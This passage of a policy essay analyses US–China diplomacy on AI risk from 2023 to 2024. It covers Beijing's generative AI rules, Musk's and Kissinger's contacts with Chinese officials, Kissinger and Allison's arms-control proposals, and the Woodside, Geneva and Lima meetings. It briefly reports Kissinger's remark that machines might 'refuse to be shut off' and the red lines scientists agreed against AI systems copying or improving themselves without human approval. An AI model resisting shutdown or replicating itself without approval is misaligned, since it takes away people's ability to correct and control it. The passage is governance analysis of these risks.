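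The final version, which AGORA reproduces in English translation as *Interim Measures for the Management of Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2023), has 24 articles. The political requirement is still first in the list of services' obligations. Security assessments now apply to services with "public opinion properties or the capacity for social mobilization", meaning those that could influence or organise large numbers of people. Most of the articles, though, cover ordinary matters such as personal data, copyright, the labelling of generated images and users' complaints, and several encourage the industry to grow. Zou and Zhang, two legal and media scholars, conclude that the rules focus particularly on the safety of information content.

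None of the 24 articles deals with loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it. Developers do not have to test a model for dangerous abilities or limit how powerful it becomes. The regulator loosened the rules between April and July. It dropped the three-month deadline and the real-name requirement, and it replaced the requirement that generated content be true and accurate with a call for "effective measures" to make it more so. Most importantly, the rules no longer apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. The lawyers 段, 蔡 and 金 (2023), in *平衡与发展* ("Balance and Development"), welcomed this exemption because it greatly reduced the burden on companies during development. The exemption also means that a laboratory could train a very powerful model and use it internally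 without coming under the rules, which is where the danger would begin in Musk's scenario.

The omission of loss of control from China's July 2023 rules should not count too heavily against Musk's claim. No Chinese company was near superintelligence in 2023, and American federal law did not deal with loss of control that July either. Requiring companies to keep their models within political limits also gives them a reason to learn how to steer models, which might one day help with other kinds of safety. The final text, unlike the April draft, commits the state to taking part in writing international rules for generative AI, which fits what Musk said about a cooperative framework. But the same article encourages independent innovation in algorithms and chips. The rules can be explained without the warning Musk says he delivered, because they fit a government that was worried about what chatbots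 might tell its citizens and did not want to hold its companies back.

### Gallagher's reply

Gallagher rejected Musk's description of China as a member of "Team Humanity". He thought "Team Genocidal Communism" was more accurate, and cited China's threat to Taiwan and its use of technology to control the Uighurs, a mostly Muslim people in western China. The Washington Times (2023) gives the rest of his case. "In what other international framework have they been a constructive actor?" he asked. He said American experts had spent a decade arguing for sharing risky virus research with China, and that this had ended in a "pandemic-level disaster". In the near term he expected the Communist Party to use AI for "total techno totalitarian control". He feared that Musk's warning would not be enough to slow China's AI programme, even if its leaders took it seriously.

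Some of these arguments are weaker than others. The remark about the pandemic assumes that the virus came from a laboratory, but American intelligence agencies disagreed about its origin. His question about international frameworks has some answers. China joined the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in 1992 and has not announced a nuclear test since 1996, though it has refused to negotiate over the size of its arsenal. The Party's treatment of the Uighurs, however grave, has no bearing on whether it fears a superintelligence. A repressive government can fear losing power as much as any other, and Musk's argument was meant for such a government.

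Gallagher's prediction that fear would not slow China down directly challenges the weak step in Musk's reasoning. The rules that Beijing published the next day give Gallagher some support, because they regulated what AI services told the public but did not restrict development. He and Musk could both have been right about the Party's motives, since it may well want to use AI to increase its control over citizens and also fear an AI that it cannot control.

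Musk returned to the subject later in the conversation. "I'm kind of pro-China," he said. He admitted to "some vested interests in China" but insisted he honestly thought the country was underrated. China was Tesla's second-largest market, and the Shanghai factory had produced over half of the cars Tesla sold in 2022. In April 2023 the company had announced another Shanghai plant, to make large batteries for storing electricity. Musk also had reason to reassure Beijing, which was uneasy about Starlink, his satellite internet service. Ukraine was using Starlink in its war with Russia, and the service can get around government communication blackouts.

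Tesla's business in Shanghai gives Musk good reason to describe Chinese leaders as sensible people who listen. But he was warning about AI long before Tesla built anything there, and telling officials that their government might fall is unlikely to please them. His business interests cast more doubt on his account of their reply than on his account of what he told them. They don't weaken the argument about the Party's motives, which anyone could have made without going to Beijing.

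### Bletchley

Britain held the first AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023, and invited China over the objections of some politicians who saw it as a rival. Musk attended, and on the second day he spoke publicly with the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, in London. He called the invitation to China "very good", according to Fortune (2023), and said of the Chinese that "if they're not participants, it's pointless", as The Irish Times' *AI will render all jobs obsolete, Elon Musk tells AI safety summit* (2023) reports. His reason, quoted in Taipei Times (2023), was that it would be good if the United States, Britain and China were "aligned on safety", because "that's where the leadership is generally". In July he had said that China was definitely interested in a common framework, but in London he spoke of its agreement as something to hope for.

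Musk was gloomier online. Several hours before the summit, he posted a cartoon with the comment "Sigh". In it, Britain, the United States, Europe and China discuss AI's danger to humanity while each secretly thinks about developing it first. The cartoon portrays China the same way as the others, and it fairly summarizes the objection to his own argument, that governments may sincerely fear AI and still want to develop it first.

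China signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which 28 countries warned that AI could cause "catastrophic" harm. Of Beijing's actions that year, this came closest to supporting Musk's account, because the declaration addressed the dangers of the most advanced systems, not just political content. But the declaration was not binding, so China gave up little by signing, and Britain had invited China to take part. The American and Chinese governments held their first official talks devoted to AI in Geneva in May 2024.

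## Kissinger and Allison's case for AI arms control, 2023

Kissinger turned 100 on 27 May 2023, three days before Musk landed in Beijing. That year Kissinger gave two widely reported interviews on AI and China, made his last trip to Beijing and, with Allison, wrote *The Path to AI Arms Control*. The essay was the fullest argument yet by any of the five men for talks between the US and Chinese governments.

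### The spring interviews

In an interview that CBS broadcast on 7 May, Kissinger said he was trying to call attention to AI's importance, as he had once done for nuclear weapons. He said AI's speed would make it "problematical in crisis situations". Bove (2023), in *Henry Kissinger says he wants to call attention to the dangers of A.I.*, reports that he also contrasted AI with earlier arms races, in which "you could develop plausible theories about how you might prevail". Kissinger had developed one himself in *Nuclear Weapons and Foreign Policy*, the 1957 book that made his name, where he argued that the United States could fight a limited nuclear war. Strategists could argue about such plans because physicists had measured what a bomb would do, but nobody in 2023 could say what an attack run by AI would achieve. Kissinger called the new race "a totally new problem intellectually".

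Ten days later The Economist published an interview in which Kissinger compared the situation to Europe before the First World War. Neither side had much room to make political concessions, he said, so any disturbance could be catastrophic. According to Bove's later Fortune article on the interview (2023), Kissinger thought war between two such powers had historically been inevitable, but that this was "not a normal circumstance, because of mutually assured destruction and artificial intelligence".

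Kissinger was treating AI, like nuclear weapons, as a reason for caution. But nuclear weapons make leaders cautious because they know what retaliation would do to them, and nobody had learned such a lesson about AI. The speed of AI, which worried him on CBS, could even strengthen the comparison with 1914. General staffs then had railway timetables for moving armies to the front, and each government feared that its enemy would mobilise first if it waited. Armed forces that depend on fast automated systems could put similar pressure on leaders in a crisis over Taiwan.

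Kissinger also told The Economist that machines might soon be able to "refuse to be shut off". He admitted that he had no technical basis of his own for this, saying that the scientists who believed it "know more than I do".

### Beijing, July 2023

Kissinger arrived in Beijing on 17 July. He met the defence minister, Li Shangfu, the next day, then the Communist Party's top diplomat, Wang Yi, and finally Xi on 20 July.

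Li talked about relations between the two countries in general terms. CGTN's *Defense minister* (2023) reports that he called China's peaceful development a blessing for the world, and the Associated Press (2023) that he blamed "some people on the American side" for the poor state of relations. Neither report mentions AI. Any agreement on AI in war would have needed the two defence ministries to talk to each other, but the two armed forces were hardly in contact at the time. China had broken off some official exchanges in August 2022, after Nancy Pelosi, then Speaker of the US House, visited Taiwan. According to Radio Free Asia's *Kissinger meets China's top diplomat as Kerry wraps up climate talks*, China was also refusing high-level military talks until Washington lifted its sanctions on Li.

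Kissinger and Wang did discuss AI. *Wang Yi meets Kissinger, saying US' China policy needs Kissinger's diplomatic wisdom* (2023), in the Party-controlled Global Times, ends by noting that the two men "exchanged views on artificial intelligence and the Ukraine crisis". Caixin Global's *Kissinger Back in Beijing* (2023) also lists AI among their subjects, though both outlets may have taken this from the foreign ministry. Neither reports what was said about it. Six days after the meeting, Wang became foreign minister again, so Kissinger had at least discussed AI with the man who would run Chinese diplomacy that autumn.

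No published account shows that Kissinger discussed AI arms control with Xi. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Xi Jinping Meets with Former U.S. Secretary of State Henry A. Kissinger* (2023) covers Nixon's opening to China, Taiwan and the principles Xi wanted US–China relations to follow, but does not mention AI. Like the Chinese summaries of Musk's meetings, it may omit subjects that came up.

Schmidt is the main witness to Kissinger's efforts. He spoke about their friendship at the Nixon Library in March 2025, and the Nixon Foundation's *Building a Roadmap for Navigating AI* (2025) records, in the foundation's words rather than Schmidt's, that Kissinger, at 100, was "carrying out diplomatic efforts to initiate a process of AI arms limitation talks". Kissinger turned 100 six months before he died, so this period includes both the Beijing trip and the essay. The sentence does not name anyone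 he approached or report a reply.

Kissinger and Allison write in the essay that their "discussions with key scientists in both governments" made them confident that talks could be productive, so at least one of them had raised the subject with Chinese government scientists. They do not say when, or what the scientists told them. Kissinger also met Wang Jisi, a leading Chinese scholar of the United States, in New York two days before the essay appeared. *Prof. Wang Jisi Meets with Dr. Henry Kissinger* (Hu, 2023) lists US–China relations and the Middle East among their subjects, but not AI. Kissinger was working for AI talks and discussed AI with Wang Yi, but nothing published shows that he asked Wang Yi for talks or that Wang Yi agreed to any.

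### An old friend with clients

Opinions on the trip depended largely on what people thought of Kissinger. James Zimmerman, a former chairman of the American Chamber of Commerce in Beijing, called it "nostalgia at best" and doubted that Beijing's strategy of using "old friends" to divide Americans would work. Semafor's *What Xi's meeting with 'old friend' Kissinger says about US-China relations* (2023) includes both his view and a New York Times analysis that described the welcome as part of a Chinese effort to influence Washington outside diplomatic channels. Xi met Kissinger but not Treasury Secretary Janet Yellen or Biden's climate envoy, John Kerry, when they visited Beijing that month.

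The Chinese experts Global Times consulted thought Kissinger's role was unique and, for the moment, irreplaceable. Zheng Yongnian, a political scientist in Shenzhen, said that Kissinger worried about a slide into war within five to ten years. "Of course we don't think so," he added in an interview excerpted in China Daily's *Meetings with Kissinger show willingness to talk* (2023), though he acknowledged that Western history gave grounds for the worry.

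Kissinger also had a financial interest in good relations with China. Hong Kong Free Press' *China's leader Xi Jinping hails old friend Henry Kissinger in Beijing meeting* (2023) notes that he had "grown wealthy advising businesses on China" while warning against a more hawkish American policy. He founded his consulting firm, Kissinger Associates, in 1982. In 2002 he gave up the chairmanship of the September 11 commission after a dispute over whether he had to disclose the firm's clients. Outsiders therefore cannot tell how much any client stood to gain from a particular policy on China. But he had favoured engagement with Beijing for a decade before he founded the firm, and the BBC pointed out during the visit that a private citizen can speak more frankly to foreign leaders than a diplomat can.

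Kissinger's conflict of interest matters less for the essay than for his advice on trade. A company that sells to China would gain more from the repeal of tariffs or chip controls than from a summit on AI risk, and Kissinger and Allison ask for neither. The conflict matters more for their confidence that talks would be productive, because Kissinger's access depended on Beijing's goodwill.

### The argument of the essay

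Foreign Affairs published *The Path to AI Arms Control* on 13 October 2023. Kissinger and Allison begin by noting that hardly anyone in 1945 expected the next 78 years to pass without any state using a nuclear weapon again, or so few states to have one. They give American leadership much of the credit for this success and consider its methods the best available guide for AI, although they warn that history is not a cookbook. They admit that nobody can confidently say whether AI will, for instance, let small groups make viruses that kill on a scale once possible only for great powers. But two years of discussions with technology leaders had convinced them that governments must act before such questions are settled.

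Kissinger and Allison argue that enemies can cooperate while they compete. At their peak the American and Soviet arsenals held more than 60,000 nuclear weapons, yet the two governments still found what the essay calls "islands of shared interests". One of its examples is the ban on nuclear tests in the atmosphere, which the superpowers agreed on in 1963 to protect their own people from radioactive fallout. The United States was well ahead at the time. Both sides moved their tests underground, and the Soviet arsenal kept growing. The test ban is evidence against the claim that Washington and Beijing can't cooperate on AI while they race.

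Kissinger and Allison then reject three ideas: the six-month pause that Musk had demanded, the researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's call to abolish AI, and the global regulator that the psychologist Gary Marcus wanted. They say that these essentially repeat proposals from the nuclear era that failed because they required leading states to subordinate their sovereignty. They write that "never in history" has a great power forgone a new technology that it feared a competitor might use to threaten its survival. Even Britain and France built their own nuclear weapons, despite American protection.

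The three ideas are less alike than this suggests. A pause delays a technology without giving it up. The nuclear age had a pause, which the essay does not mention. From November 1958, the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing nuclear weapons for almost three years without a treaty. The Soviet Union resumed testing in September 1961 and the next month set off the largest nuclear explosion in history. So a pause between rivals can last far longer than six months, but it can also end whenever one of them decides it has something to gain.

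The essay names three ways in which AI differs from nuclear weapons. The first is that companies are building it. Kissinger and Allison describe Microsoft, Google, Amazon, Meta, OpenAI and a few smaller firms as far ahead of any government and caught in a "gladiatorial struggle" where they are certain to give national interests too little weight. Private ownership also limits what a president can offer a rival. Nixon could promise to limit missile launchers because the US government owned them all, but Biden could promise nothing about OpenAI's next model without a new law or the company's consent. In July 2023 he obtained voluntary safety pledges from seven companies. According to FIIA, he had been slow to go further because strict rules might make the United States lose its lead and because the Pentagon now relies on civilian companies for much of its technology.

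Second, AI is digital. Its main advances "occur in the minds of human beings", where an adversary cannot count them as it could count warheads. Third, AI is moving faster. Arms control developed over decades, but restraints on AI have to come before states build it into their defences and before machines start to set their own objectives, which Kissinger and Allison report some experts expected within five years. Only two years earlier, Schmidt had guessed about fifteen. If the shorter estimate was right, a treaty negotiated at the Cold War pace would come too late, since the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty took about 25 years to negotiate and bring into force.

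The two men were nonetheless hopeful, because in 2023 they counted only two AI superpowers, and two governments can settle things that twenty cannot. That opportunity would pass as other countries caught up. The United States and the Soviet Union had largely missed a similar chance with nuclear weapons. By the time they agreed on nonproliferation in 1968, Britain, France and China already had the bomb.

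This argument is sound for training the most powerful models but weaker for controlling their spread, because a finished model is easy to copy. On 18 July 2023, the day Kissinger met Li, Meta released Llama 2, a language model that almost anyone could download and modify. No agreement between the two presidents could have recalled it. Schmidt conceded much the same in *Why Kissinger Worried About AI*, which he wrote for the second anniversary of Kissinger's death. He wrote that the great powers had agreed to restrict exports of enriched uranium and plutonium, but that AI had "no equivalent mechanism". He pointed to the Chinese company DeepSeek, which had released a powerful model that anyone could run on their own machines.

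### The proposals

Kissinger and Allison wanted Biden and Xi to talk privately about AI at or just after the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC) meeting in San Francisco that November. Each president would tell the other how he personally judged the risks, what his country was doing to prevent catastrophic uses, and how it kept its companies from "exporting risks". They would then appoint an advisory group of American and Chinese AI scientists and other thinkers to prepare the next round. As in Track II talks, the members would have no formal endorsement from their governments. The group was a more developed version of the small institutions Kissinger had suggested at Washington National Cathedral the year before. He had dropped the idea that the presidents should begin by pledging not to fight a high-tech war.

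At home, Congress and the president would set up a commission of nonpartisan former leaders from business, Congress, the armed forces and intelligence to propose mandatory safeguards. Companies would have to test new models for extreme risks before releasing them, and someone would have to track the computing power needed to train models such as GPT-4, then OpenAI's most capable. The essay cites Schmidt's National Security Commission on AI as a model for the new commission. In 2018 Kissinger had complained that governments focused too much on AI's uses in security, but in 2023 he recommended a body with that same focus.

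Formal negotiations would come later, at first among countries with advanced AI programmes. They would lead to an international framework and an agency like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), the United Nations-linked body that inspects nuclear plants to check that states do not divert material to weapons.

Of these proposals, only the domestic safeguards would limit what either country may build or use, and each government would impose those on its own companies. Arms control in the usual sense would start only with the later negotiations, and the essay does not specify which systems or uses those should restrict, so its title overstates what it proposes. The proposals are still defensible as a first step, because the superpowers also talked for years before they signed SALT.

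Kissinger and Allison had just rejected Marcus's global regulator because leading states would not subordinate their sovereignty, and an AI agency with real powers over Washington and Beijing would face the same objection. The IAEA avoids it by requiring little of the strongest countries. It lets the five recognised nuclear powers choose which civilian plants to open to its inspectors, and it inspects states that have promised not to make nuclear weapons much more thoroughly. An AI agency built the same way could help to stop dangerous models from spreading to other countries, but it would give Washington and Beijing little information about each other's laboratories.

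### Counting what cannot be counted

Kissinger and Allison write of the nuclear era, "Where it was feasible to verify what the adversary was doing, constraints emerged." The 1963 test ban supports this. Other countries can detect the debris from an explosion in the open air, so the treaty needed no inspectors. The negotiators left out underground tests partly because they could not agree on how to inspect for them. If AI is as hard to observe as Kissinger and Allison say, their rule implies that limits will not emerge. They call AI "a distinctly different challenge" but go on to discuss its speed without addressing this problem.

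Presidents can exchange views without inspectors, but that defends only the first meeting. A better reply is that training AI also requires physical things that can be counted. Kissinger and Allison say that the essence of AI is conceptual, but they also say that only two countries have the "mass computing capacity" to train the best models. If ideas were all that mattered, many more countries could do it. What the others lack includes chips, data centres and electricity. FIIA proposes that governments track the chips used in training much as they track weapons-grade uranium and plutonium, and license companies that build risky systems. Kissinger and Allison come close to this when they ask for continuous assessment of computing power, but they want it as a domestic rule and do not suggest that the two governments check each other's numbers.

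Counting chips would not show what they are used for, because the same data centre can train a model for translation or for planning air strikes, and it looks the same from outside. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of AI who had just left Google, thought that AI was much easier than nuclear weapons to develop behind closed doors, as Bove noted in his report on the CBS interview. Kissinger's doubts from 2019 also remain, because a state that has found a useful military method will still want to hide it. A chip count could therefore support a cap on the size of each side's training runs, but it would not show what a model could do, a gap comparable to the one SALT left by not capping warheads.

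### Nixon and biological weapons

On 25 November 1969 Nixon announced that the United States would give up biological weapons, destroy its stocks and confine its research to defence. This looks like an exception to "never in history", and Kissinger, as national security adviser, directed the policy review that led to it. He and Allison do not mention the decision in the essay.

Strictly, the decision doesn't refute their claim, which covers only new technologies that a great power considers vital. The United States had been developing biological weapons since 1943, and Nixon did not believe that the country's survival depended on them. Germs were slow and unpredictable in battle, and American nuclear weapons could deter a biological attack. Limiting the claim to vital technologies makes it difficult to refute, because whenever a state gives up a weapon, a defender of the claim can say that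 the weapon was not vital.

The decision counts against the conclusion that bans must fail. Nixon gave up the weapons without waiting for the Soviet Union to do the same and with no way to check whether it had. One argument for giving them up was that biological weapons were a cheap way to kill large numbers of people, so American research might teach weaker states to threaten the United States. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist who knew Kissinger, had pressed this argument on him. An AI system that helps people make viruses would likewise add little to the power of a country that already has nuclear weapons, but a great deal to the power of a terrorist group. Washington or Beijing could forbid such systems and still race to develop other kinds of AI.

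The Soviet Union signed the 1972 convention banning biological weapons and then secretly expanded its programme, which ran for most of two decades. The United States could tolerate being cheated because it had decided in 1969 that it did not need the weapons. A country that gave up a militarily valuable use of AI would lose much more if its rival cheated. The 1969 decision is therefore a good precedent for banning uses of AI that neither military much wants, but a poor one for banning superintelligence, which many people in both countries expect to be decisive.

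The ABM Treaty, which Kissinger and Allison cite as a success, is a harder case for their "never in history" rule. Both superpowers were building missile defences and each feared the other's, but in 1972 they agreed to a limit of two sites each. They continued their research, so they had not forgone the technology, but they had accepted limits on deploying something each feared in the other's hands. The treaty suggests that the rule excludes much less than their essay implies.

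### Help from a rival under export controls

On 17 October 2023, four days after the essay appeared, the Commerce Department tightened its controls on chip sales to China. Kissinger and Allison do not discuss the controls, only China's lag in chipmaking. A month later The Strategist published the objection that Beijing was unlikely to help with nonproliferation while it was itself a target. The article describes a choice between Cold War containment, in which a state denies a rival the technology it needs, and containment as Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, uses the word. Suleyman means keeping the technology itself under control, which requires Chinese help. Beijing had already responded to earlier chip controls in July by restricting exports of gallium and germanium, metals that chipmakers need.

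The United States and the Soviet Union cooperated on nonproliferation when their relations were worse than US–China relations in 2023. They signed the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty in July 1968, while North Vietnam was using Soviet missiles to shoot down American aircraft. If an AI model could help terrorists start a pandemic, China would be in danger regardless of US chip controls. But the 1968 treaty recognised the Soviet Union as a nuclear power, while the chip controls are meant to keep China behind. Chinese leaders might reasonably suspect that American proposals to stop the spread of AI had the same purpose.

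Kissinger and Allison partly answer this suspicion by writing of "two AI superpowers", which treats China as an owner of the technology with an interest in guarding it. Kissinger had taken a similar line with Wang in Beijing, where, according to the Global Times, he said that the two countries should treat each other as equals and that attempts by either to isolate or block the other were unacceptable. Kissinger and Allison do not say whether the chip controls were such an attempt. But the controls were the most obvious concession Xi could have asked of Washington in return, and a serious plan for the summit would have needed an answer to that request.

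An article in The Strategist proposes starting instead with the Australia Group, a set of governments that coordinate export rules on materials for chemical and biological weapons. The group would extend those rules to large language models and other AI tools that could help people build such weapons. This would be easier to arrange because China is not a member and would not have to agree. For the same reason, the rules would not cover models that Chinese companies release, which is a large gap if China is one of only two AI superpowers.

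### Whether the nuclear comparison misleads

A wider objection is that nuclear weapons are the wrong model for AI. FIIA collects several versions of it. Some experts think that talk of catastrophe distracts people from more likely harms, such as the failure of an AI system that runs a power grid. Others worry that lessons from nuclear weapons will crowd out the new rules AI needs. FIIA adds that leaders who see AI as an arms race expect to lose standing if they fall behind, so they hurry and take more risks. AI also has far more uses than a warhead, and governments would have to agree on which dangers to tackle first.

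Kissinger and Allison had anticipated part of this objection. They write that the differences between AI and nuclear weapons are "at least as significant as the similarities", and they use the Cold War mainly to show that bitter rivals can agree to restrain themselves. The objection does little to weaken that modest comparison, but it is stronger against the proposed agency, which they take directly from the nuclear age, and against the assumption that two governments can manage a technology that companies build and almost anyone can copy.

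Nuclear negotiators had another advantage, because after Hiroshima every government knew what the weapon did. In early 2023 Michael Osborne, a machine learning researcher at Oxford, proposed an AI nonproliferation agreement, which he said might be possible if people came to see advanced AI as a danger comparable to nuclear weapons. Biden and Xi had no such shared understanding of AI. Kissinger and Allison wanted each president to start by telling the other how he judged the risks, and this is the part of their plan that best fits the problem. Without that step, negotiators could spend years on limits for a danger that one side did not believe in.

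FIIA offers a different starting point, a Cold War idea called graduated reciprocation in tension reduction (GRIT). One power takes a small voluntary step, invites the others to match it and keeps trying. FIIA suggests that the European Union might go first, since it cares less about military advantage than the United States, China or Russia. Because Europe would give up less by holding back, its example would also put less pressure on Washington and Beijing to follow. A first step by the United States or China would have more influence, as Nixon's did in 1969.

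Biden and Xi discussed AI, as Kissinger and Allison had urged, when they met near San Francisco on 15 November 2023. Kissinger died two weeks after the meeting.

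## What the two governments did, 2023–2024

Kissinger and Allison published their essay 33 days before Biden and Xi met near San Francisco. By the end of 2024 the two governments had partly adopted one of their proposals, that the presidents should discuss AI, and Biden had taken some of the domestic steps they recommended. Nobody had set up the joint group of scientists, the national commission or the international agency they also proposed. The presidents' most specific agreement, a sentence about nuclear weapons in November 2024, was not among the essay's proposals.

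### Woodside

Biden and Xi met on 15 November 2023 at Filoli, a country estate in Woodside, California. The White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023) has one sentence on AI, after the passages on fentanyl and on reopening military contacts. The presidents agreed that the risks of advanced AI needed attention and that they would "improve AI safety through U.S.-China government talks". Arms control appears only near the end, in a list of subjects for routine consultation that also includes agriculture and disability.

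Caixin Global's *Xi-Biden Meeting Yields Pledge for Better Military Communications, Anti-Drug Cooperation* (2023) describes the result as an intergovernmental dialogue on the risks of advanced AI. The Carnegie Endowment (2023), a Washington think tank, called it a "modest deliverable" and noted that the governments had not made clear what form the talks would take or what they would cover. In May 2026 the Los Angeles Times reported that Xi and his foreign minister, Wang Yi, had seemed serious at Woodside about a channel for AI emergencies, a kind of "red phone". Wang had discussed AI with Kissinger in July 2023. But the newspaper's report appeared when both governments were again considering such a channel, and the White House's 2023 summary does not mention one.

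In *How Henry Kissinger Shaped My Life*, a tribute published that December, Allison (2023) recalled that he and Kissinger had urged the presidents to hold a "serious, extended discussion of AI arms control". He wrote that this happened at Woodside and gave Kissinger "some satisfaction". His account is generous to the summit. Their earlier essay had called for each president to explain how he personally judged the risks and what he was doing about his own country's companies. The presidents may have done so in private, but their governments announced only that officials would talk.

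### The rest of the essay's list

The essay had proposed that a joint group of scientists prepare the presidents' next discussion, but the presidents gave the job to officials. Neither Congress nor the White House created the commission of former leaders. The House of Representatives formed a task force in February 2024, but its members were sitting politicians.

Biden did more about safeguards for companies. On 30 October 2023 he signed an executive order that required developers of the most powerful models to report their training runs and safety test results to the government, and owners of very large computing clusters to report those clusters. This resembles the essay's proposals for mandatory testing and tracking of computing power, but a company only had to report its test results and could release the model regardless of what they showed. The order came 17 days after the essay, but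 the White House had announced in July that it was drafting one.

The nearest thing to an international framework was a pair of resolutions at the United Nations General Assembly in 2024. The United States proposed one on safe and trustworthy AI, China proposed another on helping poorer countries build AI capacity, and each co-sponsored the other's. Neither resolution is binding or creates an agency like the IAEA.

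### Geneva

The two governments took six months to arrange the talks promised at Woodside. In January 2024 two researchers at Tsinghua University, Wang Yifan and Zhu Rongsheng, suggested an agenda in a Chinese magazine. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, translated their article as *What Topics Can Be Discussed in the China-U.S. Artificial Intelligence Dialogue*. Wang and Zhu thought the idea of a super-AI exterminating humanity had a touch of "science fiction and romanticism". They doubted that the major AI powers would agree on arms control soon, and saw more room for cooperation against crime and terrorism. They also wanted the two sides to discuss the misuse of export controls. Much of what happened in May could have been predicted from their article.

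The delegations met in Geneva on 14 May. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for critical and emerging technology, led the American side, and the Commerce Department also sent officials. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side. According to the Chinese account translated by the newsletter Geopolitechs (2024), he brought people from the science and industry ministries, the state planning agency, the internet regulator and the Communist Party's foreign affairs office. Neither government listed anyone from its defence ministry.

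Before the Geneva talks, an American official told reporters that Washington hoped to find out whether some rules on AI could be "embraced by all countries" (CNBC Africa, *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*). Afterwards, the White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) called the discussion "candid and constructive" and mentioned American concern about misuse of AI, including by China. The Chinese side protested against American "restrictions and pressure" and said the United Nations should be the main channel for governing AI. The governments announced no agreement and no date for another meeting, and the Biden administration never held a second one.

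Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times that the Americans had arrived with high hopes. The Chinese delegates treated the danger of runaway AI as an academic question and soon turned the conversation to export controls, which Beijing regarded as another attempt to hold China back. The American delegation included officials from the Commerce Department, which administers those controls.

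Several American analysts blame poor preparation. Ryan Hass, who takes part in the Brookings–Tsinghua dialogue, called the meeting "shambolic" on Brookings' podcast and said the two sides expected different agendas. Singer (2026), in *Trump and Xi Should Tackle a Previously Impossible AI Conversation*, writes that the Americans sent technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while China sent foreign policy experts who wanted the export controls lifted. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, also blame mismatched delegations, but they say the meeting focused on military uses of AI, which seems inconsistent with the two lists of participants.

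Better preparation would have spared the Americans a surprise but probably would not have prevented the disagreement. Yang's delegation included the science ministry and the internet regulator, so it had people who understood AI. China wanted chips, and according to Singer the United States rejected any exchange of "chips for safety" in 2024. A different Chinese delegation would presumably have made the same complaint.

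Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, puts more weight on what the Chinese believed. He told the Los Angeles Times that they see any American proposal to limit a capability as "a trap". He also said that loss of control seemed abstract to them because they were "not as AGI-pilled" as the Americans, meaning less convinced that artificial general intelligence was coming and would transform everything. Daniel Remler, who led AI policy at the State Department and was in the room, doubts that the Chinese were as uninterested or uninformed as they claimed. He points out that Chinese technologists follow American AI closely and that some complain openly about their shortage of computing power.

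Musk said in July 2023 that his warning about superintelligence had resonated with China's leaders, but their representatives brushed the subject aside in Geneva ten months later, which makes his account look weaker. He could still be right if, as Remler suspects, the delegates wanted chips, because that gave them a reason to sound unworried whatever their superiors thought. Some Chinese people outside government did take the danger seriously. In March 2024 Chinese and Western scientists met in Beijing for the International Dialogues on AI Safety, an unofficial series, and agreed on red lines that included AI systems copying or improving themselves without human approval. Guest and Williams note that people from Chinese companies were among the signatories.

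This is an argument for the joint scientific group that Kissinger and Allison wanted. Its members might at least have agreed on which dangers were real before the diplomats met, though they could not have offered Yang anything on chips.

### Allison's paper of October 2024

Allison returned to the subject five months after Geneva, in a paper that grew out of a week of discussions at the Aspen Strategy Group. In 2023 he and Kissinger had called the prospect of catastrophe compelling enough for governments to act at once, but now he wrote that "no one knows" how likely the worst risks are or what to do about them. He took some comfort from the 1940s, when shrewd people were just as unsure what to do about the atomic bomb. Henry Stimson, the American secretary of war, for example, had advised Harry Truman to share the atomic monopoly with Stalin and Churchill.

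He reported that the American national security community was "virtually unanimous" that the United States must stay ahead in AI, and assumed that Xi wanted the same for China. Many strategists had concluded that discussing the risks with Beijing was "a fool's errand". He disagreed, again citing nonproliferation and the warhead locks as cases in which enemies had a common interest. He also gave a recent example, writing that when Russia threatened to use nuclear weapons in Ukraine, American statecraft and "imaginative collaboration" with Xi's China persuaded Vladimir Putin that using them would be a very bad idea.

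The paper is weakest on American companies. Allison dismissed proposals to nationalise the leading AI firms as "sheer fantasy". He also expected that, without a catastrophe, Washington would have no more success in limiting AI over the next decade than it had with social media. He may well have been right, but if so, it is hard to see what an American president could offer in arms control talks. Xi would have to accept limits on Chinese laboratories in return for a promise that, by Allison's own forecast, Washington could not enforce at home. Allison does not address this problem, whereas in 2023 he and Kissinger had at least proposed the mandatory safeguards that would have made such a promise credible.

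His examples suggest a narrower kind of agreement that does not depend on the companies. Governments own nuclear weapons and decide how to launch them, so two governments can agree on launch rules without asking OpenAI or Baidu.

### Lima

On 16 November 2024 Biden and Xi held their last meeting as presidents, in Lima. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed "the need to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". China had never said this before, as New Hampshire Public Radio (2024) noted. The readout adds that both sides should develop military AI prudently. The Chinese foreign ministry omitted that sentence from its main account, *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), but its spokesperson included it in a fuller one, *An Overview of the Meeting Between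 Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024).

The statement's value was open to question, since few people wanted to let a computer start a nuclear war. Sullivan himself told reporters that he saw no imminent risk of anyone handing the weapons over to AI, according to the White House's *On-the-Record Press Gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan on President Biden's Meeting* (2024). He was concerned that two nuclear powers with advanced AI might be unable to agree on "basically anything" in either field, and said "you need to start somewhere". He described the statement as nuclear risk reduction, the effort to avoid mistakes and miscalculation, and distinguished it from arms control, which he defined as a matter of how many weapons a country has and where it deploys them.

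The agreement was harder to reach than its content suggests. A reporter reminded Sullivan that China had recently refused to sign a text from a summit in Seoul that contained a similar principle, and asked whether Beijing had changed its position. Sullivan said only, "We did not have this agreement at Woodside. We had this agreement today." He wrote in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the agreed sentence took more than a year to negotiate. Russia had opposed similar wording in international bodies, so by accepting it China would be seen to break with Moscow.

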